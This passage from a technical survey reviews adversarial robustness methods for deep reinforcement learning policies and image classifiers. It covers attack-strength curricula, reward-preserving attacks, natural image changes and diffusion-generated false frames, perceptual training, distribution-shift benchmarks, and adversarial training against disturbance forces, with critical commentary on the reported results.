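| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 2.31 |

The second policy is better when the noise is weak and worse when it is strong. At s = 2, outside the training range, its error is nearly twice that of the policy trained at the maximum. Deep policies are more complicated than one multiplier, and a policy with memory could estimate the noise level and adjust. But the example shows that sampling a range can improve performance within that range and worsen performance outside it.

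### Raising the strength in stages

A curriculum starts with weak attacks and makes them stronger as the agent improves. Wu and Vorobeychik found that a simple version, which raises the attack strength ε by 1/255 after each training run, did badly. Each run starts from the result of the previous one, so the damage from poor runs accumulates.

Their bootstrapped opportunistic curriculum, BCL, adds two rules. It starts from an agent that can already withstand small attacks and then repeats these steps:

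1. Train several copies of the current agent at the next value of ε.
2. Score each copy by its return without attack plus the average of its returns under attack at the new and previous values.
3. Keep the best copy as the new starting point.
4. In the opportunistic version, test this copy at higher values too, and continue from the first one it can't withstand.

Step 2 counts the return without attack because agents with a high return without attack are more stable in later stages. In its most aggressive form, step 4 skips every level that the agent has already mastered.

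The BankHeist scores below are medians of three independent experiments. Wu and Vorobeychik ran four attacks on each agent and recorded the lowest score. "Examples" means training on perturbed frames, and "bounds" means the computed output bounds of RADIAL-DQN.

| Training | No attack | 5/255 | 10/255 | 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed size, examples | 1,271 | 129 | 6 | 0 |
| Plain curriculum, examples | 1,311 | 245 | 1 | 0 |
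| Plain curriculum, bounds | 1,272 | 1,168 | 60 | 9 |
| BCL, bounds | 1,226 | 1,226 | 1,224 | 229 |
| BCL, examples | 1,286 | 1,144 | 989 | 251 |
| BCL with skipping, examples | 1,308 | 1,096 | 664 | 587 |
| BCL, bounds and then examples | 1,215 | 1,093 | 1,011 | 962 |

The plain curriculum and BCL are hard to compare on adversarial examples because the plain version started from an ordinary DQN and BCL started from RADIAL-DQN. With bounds, both versions started from RADIAL-DQN and differed only in that BCL could repeat a stage up to three times if the score without attack fell below a threshold. Allowing repeats raised the score at 10/255 from 60 to 1,224. This is strong evidence that discarding failed runs helps, though part of the improvement comes from the extra computation.

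In Pong, BCL agents trained on adversarial examples played almost perfectly under perturbations of 25/255. RADIAL-DQN scored −17.7 at only 5/255 under a 30-step PGD attack, although it had scored a perfect 21 at 5/255 in Oikarinen and colleagues' ten-step test. The gap between those two scores is further evidence that the ten-step attack was too weak.

Skipping reduced the average number of training runs from 66 to 19 in Pong and from 60 to 42 in BankHeist. It also often improved robustness, perhaps because the agent had less time to overfit to particular small perturbations.

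BCL greatly enlarges the training range, but these scores don't show whether its agents hold up better beyond that range. The last BankHeist agent trained up to 15/255, the strongest attack in its test. The 66 runs in Pong match three runs at every level from 4/255 to 25/255, which suggests that training there also reached the strongest attack tested.

Addepalli and colleagues train classifiers with an attack budget that grows during a single run. The budget stays at a quarter of its final value for the first quarter of training and then rises steadily. With a final budget of 16/255, it passes 12/255 after three quarters of the run, and training then alternates between two kinds of example. In one, the attack must keep the image perceptually similar to the original, and the network is trained to keep its output unchanged. In the other, the attack has no such restriction, and the target blends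 the network's outputs for the original and for a strongly perturbed image, so the output may partly change. Their networks outperformed those trained with PGD, TRADES and AWP at both 8/255 and 16/255.

### Adapting the strength to the model or the example

A curriculum fixes the order of strengths in advance. Other methods set the strength from measurements taken during training. SORA compares the gradient at the start of the jump with the gradient at the end. If the loss rises in a straight line, the two agree and a long jump is safe. Let v be a running average of this agreement, equal to 1 when the gradients are identical. The longest jump for the next batch is

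$$\min\Big(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\Big)$$

and the program draws a separate length for each pixel value between zero and this limit. At ε = 8/255 the cap 2ε is about 0.063, so the rule shortens the jump only when v falls below about 0.68. On CIFAR-10 the limit stayed at the cap almost throughout training, while on PathMNIST it moved up and down repeatedly.

In Teymourian and colleagues' ablation on PathMNIST, the adaptive limit contributed much more to accuracy under PGD than the varied jump lengths they stress. Removing the limit reduced accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random draw reduced it only to 45.4%.

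For policies, Liu and colleagues' method, A2P, adapts the weight ε of the attacker's action based on the distance d between the agent's action and the attacker's. They say the rule weakens the attack when the two actions are close, but their printed formula strengthens it, raising ε when d is below its running average. Either way, the rule doesn't account for how much the attack reduces the agent's return. Agents trained with A2P did better than agents trained with randomly chosen values of ε when the robot's mass and friction changed.

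Another of their results casts doubt on the mechanism. One setting in their sensitivity test keeps the running average at its initial value of zero. With the printed formula, ε can then only shrink, and the attack disappears. Yet on Hopper, this setting had a return of 2,566 under an attack on observations, compared with 2,621 for the setting they recommend, with standard deviations of about 800 for both.

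Classifiers can be trained with a different attack strength for each example. Friendly adversarial training stops the attack on an image once the network has misclassified it a set number of times, and raises that number as training proceeds. Images near a decision boundary therefore receive smaller perturbations than images far from one. In experiments by Addepalli and colleagues with a budget of 16/255, friendly adversarial training had 10 points higher clean accuracy than PGD training, but 4 points lower accuracy under attack at 16/255. MMA training sets each example's budget to its margin.

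Individual strengths don't prevent catastrophic overfitting by themselves. ATAS, the method that collapsed at 12/255, already sets the length of the jump for each image:

$$\text{jump} = \frac{2c\,\varepsilon}{c + \sqrt{v_i}}$$

Here v_i is a running average of the squared gradient length for image i, and c is 0.01. An image with almost no gradient gets a jump of 2ε, and one with a gradient length of 0.01 gets a jump of ε. The jump size depends on how steep the loss is, whereas SORA's rule uses how much the loss curves.

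Wu and Vorobeychik argued that setting a separate attack strength for each input makes no sense in reinforcement learning, because success is measured by a policy's total reward, not the accuracy of one prediction. Assigning a strength to a state would require estimating how much an attack there would reduce future return.

### Reward-preserving attacks

Schott and colleagues build their method on such an estimate. Their criterion requires that, under every attack, the agent can still achieve a return at least a fraction α of the way from the worst-case return to the nominal one, which was 68 in the earlier example.

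The choice of α also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. Apart from a correction term that shrinks with the size of the uncertainty set, the safer route is better when its worst-case advantage exceeds its nominal disadvantage multiplied by α/(1 − α). If the safer route has a nominal value of 90 and the risky one 100, the safer route's worst-case value must be more than 15 higher at α = 0.6, but only about 4 higher at α = 0.3. If the uncertainty set is so large that the worst attack destroys all reward everywhere, no route has a worst-case advantage, and the agent learns to cope with disturbances along its usual path but not to take a safer one. The set therefore needs a moderate radius. With α = 0.3, the agent reached its goal in the grid world where standard robust planning had kept it away.

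For deep policies, Schott and colleagues split each attack into a direction A of length 1 and a magnitude η, so the agent observes x + ηA instead of x. They take the direction from an existing attack, such as the one that lowers the critic's estimate of the chosen action, and introduce a new way to choose η.

Two further networks guide this choice. The first predicts the return if the attacker uses magnitude η now and reward-preserving magnitudes afterwards. The second predicts the return if the attacker uses the same magnitude at every step. The second network's prediction at η = 0 is the nominal value, and its prediction at the full radius η_B is used as the worst-case value. Both networks predict returns for the slowly updated copy of the policy.

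At each step, the program calculates the required return from the second network. It then uses the first network to predict the return for 40 candidate magnitudes, starting at η_B and multiplying by 0.75 each time, and selects the largest magnitude whose predicted return meets the requirement. With η_B = 0.3, the first four candidates are 0.3, 0.225, 0.169 and 0.127. If their predicted returns were 50, 61, 70 and 78 and the required return were 68, the program would select 0.169.

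It doesn't always attack at the selected magnitude η*. It draws the actual magnitude from an exponential distribution with rate

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln(0.01)}{\eta^*}$$

which exceeds η* in 1% of draws. A second, larger radius caps the result. The occasional strong attack gives the networks data on magnitudes beyond the permitted one, which they need in order to predict the returns there. The networks also have to keep learning throughout. As the policy changes, it visits new states, and outdated predictions could make the attacks vanish or jump to the maximum.

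Schott and colleagues first checked the method on a fixed HalfCheetah agent. Lower values of α produced larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. They then trained the agent for another 30 million steps under attack. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 performed well across the tested strengths, and 0.6 performed best. The best runs used a radius η_B of 0.3 and a cap of 0.5. Under the main attack, the agent trained with α = 0.6 had a higher return than the uniformly trained agents at every tested strength, including zero.

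The test magnitudes stopped at 0.2, below the training cap of 0.5, so these results show good coverage of part of the training range, not extrapolation beyond it. Training only occasionally reached the upper end of the tested range. About 5% of draws exceeded 0.2 in states where the program selected the full 0.3, and one in 10,000 did where it selected 0.1.

The reward-preserving agents may also have done better than agents trained with uniform sampling partly because they trained mostly on weak attacks. The exponential distribution has a mean of about 0.22η*, so their average training attack was at most about 0.065, while a uniform draw between 0 and 0.3 averages 0.15. Testing an exponential distribution that ignored the state would separate this effect from the benefit of matching strength to the state, but the comparison covered only constant and uniform magnitudes.

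All of these deep-learning results come from the same small set of HalfCheetah experiments. Schott and colleagues also give an algorithm for attacks on the dynamics, where the critic would have to account for the agent's action, but they have not tested it with deep policies.

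## Perturbations of a different kind

A larger attack of the usual type still adds a small number to each pixel. A camera tilt or a change in lighting alters the observation differently, and can look slight while falling far outside the set of perturbations used in training. If a white ball on a black background moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edges change by up to 255 grey levels, while robust Atari policies typically train against changes of a single level.

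### Simple image changes in Atari games

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied six simple changes to the frames that Atari policies receive: brightness and contrast adjustment, blurring, rotation, shifting, compression artefacts and perspective transformation. The settings were fixed for each game, so the attacker needed no knowledge of the policy. In Pong, the rotation was 3 degrees and the shift was two pixels along one axis and one along the other. For comparison, Korkmaz also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation to each frame that changes the policy's action.

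The impact of a change is the fraction of the score that it removes, relative to the lowest score possible in the game:

$$I = \frac{\text{score without attack} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{score without attack} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

Korkmaz used LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) to measure how different two frames look. LPIPS passes both images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal activations. The resulting distance tracks human judgements of similarity fairly well and is 0 for identical frames. The table gives the impact on ordinary policies in three of the five games, with the LPIPS distance in brackets.

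| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised attack | 0.982 (0.066) | 0.451 (0.262) | 0.995 (0.613) |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.966 (0.031) | 0.913 (0.011) | 1.000 (0.219) |
| Blurring | 0.979 (0.167) | 0.635 (0.071) | 1.000 (0.035) |
| Rotation | 0.997 (0.052) | 0.635 (0.028) | 0.990 (0.102) |
| Shifting | 0.985 (0.049) | 0.865 (0.065) | 1.000 (0.246) |
| Compression artefacts | 0.980 (0.024) | 0.884 (0.133) | 0.962 (0.251) |
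| Perspective | 0.998 (0.040) | 0.865 (0.012) | 0.996 (0.014) |

Some of the distances are similar, but Korkmaz did not equalise them. Across all five games, the simple change had a smaller distance than the optimised attack in 27 of 30 comparisons, and did at least as much damage in 24. Ordinary policies are clearly fragile in many directions that can be found without an optimiser.

The comparison is weaker evidence about the worst case, because the optimised attack does not account for how much the changed action reduces the agent's reward. Some of the simple changes were also easy to notice, such as the brightness and contrast setting in Pong, which turns a grey level of 100 into 210.

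### Are adversarially trained policies worse?

Korkmaz also tested policies trained with RADIAL and with SA-DDQN, a variant of SA-DQN, on BankHeist and Pong. With the same settings as before, 32 of the 36 impacts were above 0.95, whether or not the policy was adversarially trained. The test can't rank policies when nearly all of them fail completely. The four lower impacts were all on adversarially trained policies. In BankHeist, for example, blurring had an impact of 0.003 on the SA-DDQN policy and 0.983 on the ordinary policy.

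The finding that adversarially trained policies are less robust comes mainly from a second test, in which Korkmaz varied the strength of the brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Over wide ranges, the ordinary policy kept more of its score than the adversarially trained one. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel made the adversarially trained policy collapse almost completely but had a negligible effect on the ordinary one.

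This result is hard to reconcile with the PGD tests of Oikarinen and colleagues. Their SA-DQN agents lost little or nothing in Pong and BankHeist under PGD at 3/255, a limit that brightening a frame by 3.1 grey levels only just exceeds. Perhaps PGD failed to find a perturbation as simple as a uniform brightening, which would be further evidence that the attack was weak. The discrepancy may also arise because the agents came from different training runs.

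An earlier paper, *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021), offers a possible cause. It computed the smallest perturbations that changed a policy's action in three Atari games. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low spatial frequencies carry broad features such as overall brightness and high frequencies carry fine detail. The perturbations for SA-DDQN had more of their energy in low frequencies than those for ordinary policies, so adversarial training may have made the policy more sensitive to broad changes. But the spectrum would shift in the same way if training had removed only the weaknesses to fine detail.

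The same study set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how far the Q-value of the chosen action fell. In Pong, the ordinary policy's sensitivity was as spread out as if about 2,500 of the 7,056 pixels mattered equally, compared with about four for SA-DDQN. A second measure, based on action probabilities instead of Q-values, showed almost no difference in spread, so the concentration depends on the measure. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) later found that robust training led to different unstable directions from ordinary training, and that the directions under robust training fluctuated much more over time. Both studies suggest that adversarial training moves some weaknesses instead of eliminating them.

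Two games are a narrow basis for a general claim about adversarial training. Korkmaz also does not describe using image augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly shifted, rotated or recoloured copies of each image. Without it, nothing in training would have taught either type of policy that a tilted frame shows the same game.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated four of the changes, with milder rotations and shifts. Their comparison includes DMBP, a defence that reconstructs the true frame before the policy acts on it. Without attack, an ordinary DQN scored 21 in Pong and 34.1 in Freeway.

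| Change | Pong: DQN | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: DMBP | Freeway: DQN | Freeway: SA-DQN | Freeway: DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blurring | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN did better than the ordinary DQN in five of the eight comparisons, though two of those differences, both in Pong, were only one or two points. It did worse under rotation and shifting in Freeway. The standard deviation of its score was zero in every row, so the repeated runs probably replayed the same game and added no information.

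Together, the two studies give strong evidence that training at 1/255 offers little protection against rotation and shifting. The evidence that this training makes policies worse is much weaker and covers only some changes in some games.

DMBP handled most of the changes, although its reconstruction model was trained only on clean frames. After fine-tuning on randomly rotated or shifted frames, it also scored 20 in Pong under a 3-degree rotation and 18.8 under a shift of two pixels along one axis and one along the other. This is consistent with the objection about augmentation, but the experiment doesn't show whether augmentation would help a policy such as SA-DQN as much.

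### Realistic false frames

DMBP uses a diffusion model, a neural network trained to turn noise into a realistic image by removing the noise in small steps. DMBP guides this reconstruction with the agent's recent observations. DP-DQN, another diffusion defence, combines a similar denoiser with a policy trained for the worst case among the possible true states. Both withstand pixel attacks with budgets many times larger than 1/255.

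Sun and colleagues argue that this success is due in large part to a weakness of the attacks. In a driving simulator, a perturbation of 15/255 covers the camera image with visible grain but doesn't move the pedestrians at the crossing, so a good denoiser can remove the grain and recover the scene.

Suppose the ball in Pong covers four pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving it elsewhere changes eight pixels by 0.5 each, a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.41. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 frame by 15/255 leaves the ball in place but has an l2 norm of 4.94. An l-infinity budget of 15/255 allows this larger perturbation but rules out moving the ball, because 0.5 is 8.5 times the budget.

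The SHIFT attack uses a diffusion model to generate false frames that look like ordinary frames from the environment but lead the policy to a bad action. One version builds on what has really happened so far, and might remove a pedestrian from the crossing while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The other continues an imagined history, and might show the car already past the crossing. The next table shows how DP-DQN performed in Freeway when each attack acted at every step.

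| Attack | Score | Steps with a changed action |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.5% |
| PGD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 3.2% |
| PA-AD, 15/255 | 29.0 | 10.3% |
| Rotation by 1 degree | 27.2 | 26.9% |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 22.1% |
| SHIFT, true history | 21.8 | 22.8% |
| SHIFT, imagined history | 10.6 | 51.4% |

Raising the PGD budget fifteenfold lowered the agent's score by only one point. SHIFT with the true history changed the action slightly less often than the rotation did but lowered the score by 5.4 points more, so the errors it caused were more harmful.

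SHIFT can also do great damage when it attacks at only a quarter of the steps. In Pong, the true-history version lowered the scores of both SA-DQN and the undefended DQN to −20.8, while the two diffusion defences scored between −9 and −10. The corresponding figures for the imagined-history version understate how much it interferes, because the agent still receives generated frames between attacks.

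Adversarial training made no difference in Pong, but it did in other tasks. In Freeway, under the same attack on a quarter of the steps, SA-DQN scored 27.6 and the undefended DQN scored 19.6. In the driving simulator, SA-DQN did worse, scoring 6.7 to the DQN's 20.8. The comparison gives an unattacked score only for the DQN (40.3 in the simulator), so SA-DQN may have driven worse even without the attack.

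SHIFT assumes an attacker who knows the policy and its defences, sees the true state at every step and can replace the entire observation. The results are therefore more relevant to deliberate sabotage than to natural disturbances such as a tilted camera, which require none of these abilities.

### Meaning, history and the true trajectory

Sun and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off between properties that an attacker would like a false frame to have:

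- It changes the meaning, so that the closest frame the environment could really produce is not the true one.
- It fits the history, so that it could plausibly follow the frames the agent has already received.
- It stays near the true trajectory, so that the recent false frames differ little from the true ones.

Small pixel perturbations and slight rotations have the last two properties but rarely change the meaning. Removing a pedestrian changes the meaning and leaves most of the image accurate, but the person's sudden disappearance between two frames is inconsistent with the history. An imagined trajectory can change the meaning and remain consistent with itself, but it drifts from reality, and a single true frame would reveal the discrepancy.

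No existing attack does best on all three, but Sun and colleagues do not prove that such an attack is impossible. In a game with random events, an attacker could sometimes satisfy all three for a moment. If an opponent is equally likely to step left or right, a frame that shows the wrong step changes the meaning, fits the history and alters only a few pixels. Satisfying all three gets harder as the deception continues, because later frames have to agree with either the false step or the true one.

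A detector that only compares successive frames may miss the deception. In Freeway, two standard anomaly detectors flagged the pixel attacks at 15/255 but missed the PGD and PA-AD attacks at 1/255, the rotation, the shift and both versions of SHIFT.

### Snow, fog and other attacks on classifiers

Studies of image classifiers provide broader evidence on whether robustness carries over to other kinds of attack. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built a benchmark of six attacks for models trained on l-infinity or l2 perturbations. Four optimise simulated snow, simulated fog, a striped pattern called Gabor noise, and changes to an image's JPEG encoding, respectively. The fifth warps the image elastically, and the sixth is an l1 attack.

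Accuracy alone would mix up how robust a model is with how strong each attack is. The benchmark therefore compares the model M with models trained specifically against the attack A, at six attack sizes:

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{accuracy of } M \text{ under } A \text{ at size } \varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{best accuracy from training on } A \text{ at size } \varepsilon_k}$$

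A score of 100 means the model does as well as those purpose-trained models. The last column below gives the average score over the six unforeseen attacks. All the models classify photographs from ImageNet-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

| l-infinity training budget | Clean accuracy | Score under l-infinity attack | Mean score under unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
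| 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 59.8 | 36.9 |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Every adversarially trained classifier had a higher mean score than the undefended one, so some robustness carried over. But the benefit peaked at budgets of 4/255 to 8/255. From 8/255 to 16/255, robustness to the training attack kept rising while robustness to other attacks fell, so a designer who tested only with l-infinity attacks would see only the improvement.

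Training on l2 perturbations worked better, with a mean score of up to 50.7. Training on both norms at once took twice the computation and reached 50.9. Both means were far below the scores of models trained directly on the attack they were tested against, which were above 80 for each of the six attacks.

The classifier results suggest that training with a budget of 1/255, the usual one in Atari, should help with other changes more than it hurts. The exception was fog, the only attack against which l2 training brought no substantial improvement. Fog is mostly a broad, smooth haze, so this fits the idea that adversarial training helps least against low-frequency changes. But this is one attack on one dataset, and Kang and colleagues do not test that explanation.

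A network can gain some robustness to new kinds of attack without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image changes, raised a standard network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its mean score by less than six points.

### Training on perceptual distance

Another approach is to choose a training set that already contains many kinds of change. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, proposed to train against every perturbation that people would not notice. No program can compute that set exactly, so they approximate it with LPIPS:

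$$B(x) = \{x' : \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon\}$$

Here φ(x) is the list of a network's internal activations for image x, rescaled so that large layers don't dominate. The attack searches this set for the worst image, and training proceeds as usual. In an online study, LPIPS agreed well with participants' judgements of how visible seven types of perturbation were.

One test combined five attacks: l2, l-infinity, JPEG changes, recolouring and small spatial distortions. An image counted as correct only if the classifier labelled it correctly under all five. On ImageNet-100, a network trained on l-infinity perturbations was 0.5% accurate, one trained on l2 perturbations 12.3%, and one with perceptual training 32.5%. Perceptual training gave a large gain, but the network still failed on about two thirds of the images.

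Variation regularisation, a method from Dai and colleagues, can be added to either type of training. It penalises features that vary across the perturbations allowed in training. Training is slower because computing the penalty requires a search for the two allowed versions of an image whose features differ most. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, the penalty raised accuracy under a combination of l-infinity, l2, spatial and recolouring attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 72.9%. If a fraction of the images faces the worst of these attacks and the rest face none, the penalty raises overall accuracy only when that fraction is about half or more. The trade-off was better with l2 training, where accuracy under the combined attacks rose from 0.3% to 11.8% and clean accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

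Most of the gain came from spatial distortions, where accuracy rose from 4.4% to 18.6% with l-infinity training. Under l2 attacks of size 1, accuracy fell slightly, from 24.9% to 24.4%. Keeping feature variation small within one set of perturbations therefore helps much more against some attacks outside that set than against others.

The next table shows Dai and colleagues' results from adding the penalty to perceptual training on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the network must again withstand all the listed attacks.

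| Perceptual budget | Penalty | No attack | l-infinity, 8/255 | l2, size 1 | Spatial | Recolouring | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | Yes | 85.1% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 80.5% | 24.9% |
| 1 | No | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |
| 1 | Yes | 72.5% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 28.8% |

At the smaller budget, the penalty raised accuracy under the combined attacks by almost 23 percentage points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Doubling the budget without the penalty raised accuracy under the attacks slightly more, but lowered clean accuracy by 15 points. At the larger budget, the penalty raised accuracy under the attacks by only one point.

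Some of this gain may come from better protection within the training range. Under the strongest perceptual attack at its training budget of 0.5, the network was 2.2% accurate without the penalty and 29.7% accurate with it. Perceptual training uses a faster and weaker version of this attack, so the original network's training, like that of the ATLA agent on Ant, had never found the worst perturbations it was supposed to cover.

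### Attacks that a defence never claimed to stop

Korkmaz concludes from the Atari results that work on robust policies has gone in the wrong direction, and questions whether policies with certificates should be called robust. A defender of these policies can answer that SA-DDQN's certificate covers only l-infinity perturbations up to 1/255. A 3-degree rotation lies outside that set, so a policy's failure under rotation does not contradict the certificate.

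That answer holds for the certificate but not for every claim about the method. According to Korkmaz's 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues also presented SA-DQN as more robust to natural noise in the agent's perception. Tests with natural changes are a reasonable check on that broader claim, although most people wouldn't quite call a rotated frame noise.

For security, Kang and colleagues reject the narrower standard altogether, because real attackers keep adapting and do not confine themselves to small l-infinity changes. They give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ones. Even if its designer describes it accurately, a defence that stops only earlier attacks is of limited use there.

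Dai and colleagues also point out that the perceptual attack is stronger than the other attacks in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests and already includes a large part of the perturbations they can produce. Good results on those attacks then come mostly from the wide range of perturbations used in training, and are weak evidence of robustness outside that range. This matters for predicting what happens under perturbations the perceptual set leaves out, such as a visible sticker on a road sign, though it may not matter to a user, since protection is useful either way.

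Robust training can harm users if it leaves a policy more fragile to changes in lighting than ordinary training would, even when the defence's certificate doesn't cover such changes. The right comparison is therefore with an ordinarily trained policy, and the results for Atari policies are mixed.

For realistic false frames, it is better to compare a policy's score with the best score any policy could achieve. If an attacker replaces a view of a pedestrian with a plausible view of an empty crossing, a policy that receives only that frame should drive on, because that is the right action when the crossing really is empty. More adversarial training can't fix this, but a second sensor might. Sun and colleagues tested existing defences against SHIFT but did not train a new policy against it, so their scores don't show how much of the loss a better policy could have avoided.

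## Changed environments and new opponents

A false camera image changes only what a policy observes, but other disturbances change the environment itself. Someone may have rearranged the room, the floor may be slippery, or an opponent may play in an unfamiliar way. A policy can then fail even with perfect sensors, because its training seldom or never included these situations. Unlike a slippery floor, an opponent can also search for the policy's weaknesses.

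### States that training did not visit

Robust training penalises changes in action only around the states the agent visits during training, and a stronger attack can push the agent into other states. Suppose the balancing robot trained with sensor errors of up to half a degree and never leaned more than 3 degrees. Errors of a full degree cause worse actions at tilts it reached in training. They may also tip the robot to 6 degrees, where the network never trained on false readings, or even on true ones. Errors then compound, and the robot may fall even if the attack stops.

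Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested how the robustness of 706 adversarially robust image classifiers, 187 of them from published work, changes when the clean inputs shift. They replaced the usual test images with other collections of the same classes, or with images altered by 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and fog. They then attacked the new images with the norm and budget used in training, so the perturbations stayed within the training range and only the clean images changed.

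On shifted images, average accuracy under attack fell by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained on l-infinity attacks, 20 points for those trained on l2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models. Part of the decline occurs because the shifted images are harder to classify even without an attack. The most robust CIFAR-10 network fell from 93.2% to 76.0% without an attack and from 70.7% to 44.4% under attack. But of the images it classified correctly without an attack, it still classified about 76% correctly under attack before the shift and only about 58% after it, so its robustness also declined.

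For most shifts, a straight line relating robustness on the original images to robustness on the shifted ones explained over 90% of the variation between models. On CIFAR-10, each extra point of accuracy under attack on the original images came with roughly 0.7 points on the shifted ones. Li and colleagues extend the line to perfect robustness on the original images and predict 66% robustness on the shifted ones for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. These are long extrapolations, since the best CIFAR-10 model reaches 70.7% on the original images. The line fits less well for noise, fog and contrast, where the exceptions are mostly high-performing models.

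The paper describes the pattern as diminishing returns because the most robust models lose the most percentage points. The pattern is less clear in relative terms, since the best network kept 63% of its accuracy under attack, while the weakest of the 20 in the main comparison kept 58%.

A model can classify shifted images well and still fail when they are attacked. CARD-Deck, a method designed for corrupted images, was 83.5% accurate on the shifted CIFAR-10 images but 0.5% accurate when an attacker also perturbed them. Dai and colleagues' variation regularisation penalty kept accuracy under attack 1.7 points above the line, a small gain for a method not designed for such shifts.

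A policy may perform worse than these averages when it faces an attacker, who can steer the agent towards the states where it is weakest. The shifts in the benchmark do not depend on any particular network's weaknesses.

### Rearranged kitchens

Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, directly tested policies in changed states. In the video game Overcooked, their policy controls two cooks who put onions in a pot, dish out the soup and deliver it. The attacker acts only before an episode starts, when it can make up to three additions to the kitchen, such as an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The agent sees the whole kitchen correctly.

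To choose which objects to add, the attack uses gradients on recorded episodes to estimate how much each object would lower the probability of the agent's usual actions. It combines the objects with the largest estimated effects, leaving out any the agent has often encountered. The table averages scores over six kitchen layouts.

| Training | Standard kitchen | Random additions | Chosen additions |
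|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL-PPO at 1/255 | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starting kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Self-play, then BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Random additions removed 88% of the ordinary agent's score, so most of the damage required no attacker. Training against small observation changes helped a little. RADIAL-PPO scored 44 under attack, compared with 18 for ordinary self-play, but its score in the standard kitchen fell by a third. Starting training episodes in varied kitchens worked much better.

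An agent in a changed kitchen may get no reward to learn from, as can happen under an overly strong attack. BAT, the paper's own method, therefore begins with supervised learning, which trains the agent to act in changed kitchens roughly as it would in the standard one. It then continues with reinforcement learning in both. Agents can still make soup when there is an extra onion on a counter, and BAT's results confirm that much of the performance lost in changed kitchens was avoidable. BAT was trained and tested with at most three additions to a kitchen, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would perform with four or five.

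### Disturbance forces as a stand-in for changed physics

A designer can't easily list every way a real robot will differ from its simulator. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating all such differences as extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like an extra force at the contact points, opposing the motion. An agent that can withstand a wide range of forces should then also cope with changed physics.

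The RARL method trains an adversary to push on chosen parts of the robot, such as Hopper's foot or HalfCheetah's torso and feet. The agent and the adversary have opposite rewards and train in turns. ATLA later applied the same scheme to attacks on observations.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task at standard mass and friction, then tested them at other values without retraining. RARL's returns held up better than those of the same learning algorithm without an adversary, including at most combinations of mass and friction on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The paper presents these results only as plots. Without disturbances, the best RARL policy also scored higher on HalfCheetah (5,444 compared with 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 compared with 5,418), and about the same on Hopper.

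Basic mechanics partly explains why training against one kind of disturbance carried over to another here. Hopper's torso has a mass of 3.53 kg, so making it 20% heavier while the robot stands still is equivalent to pushing down on it with about 7 newtons. An adversary that can push that hard on the torso covers the heavier robot, at least approximately. An adversary limited to 5 newtons does not, and neither does one that can push only on the foot, as in the Hopper experiments. The overlap is therefore partial, and the argument doesn't guarantee that the method will work for a given change of mass.

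### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation varies the physics directly. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain quantity, such as mass or friction, and the simulator draws new values at the start of every episode. Training maximises the average return over these draws:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim P}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big]$$

Here ξ is the physical parameters, P is the distribution the designer chose, and J is the expected return of the policy with network parameters θ. As with randomly drawn attack strengths, training can trade worse performance in some settings for better performance in others.

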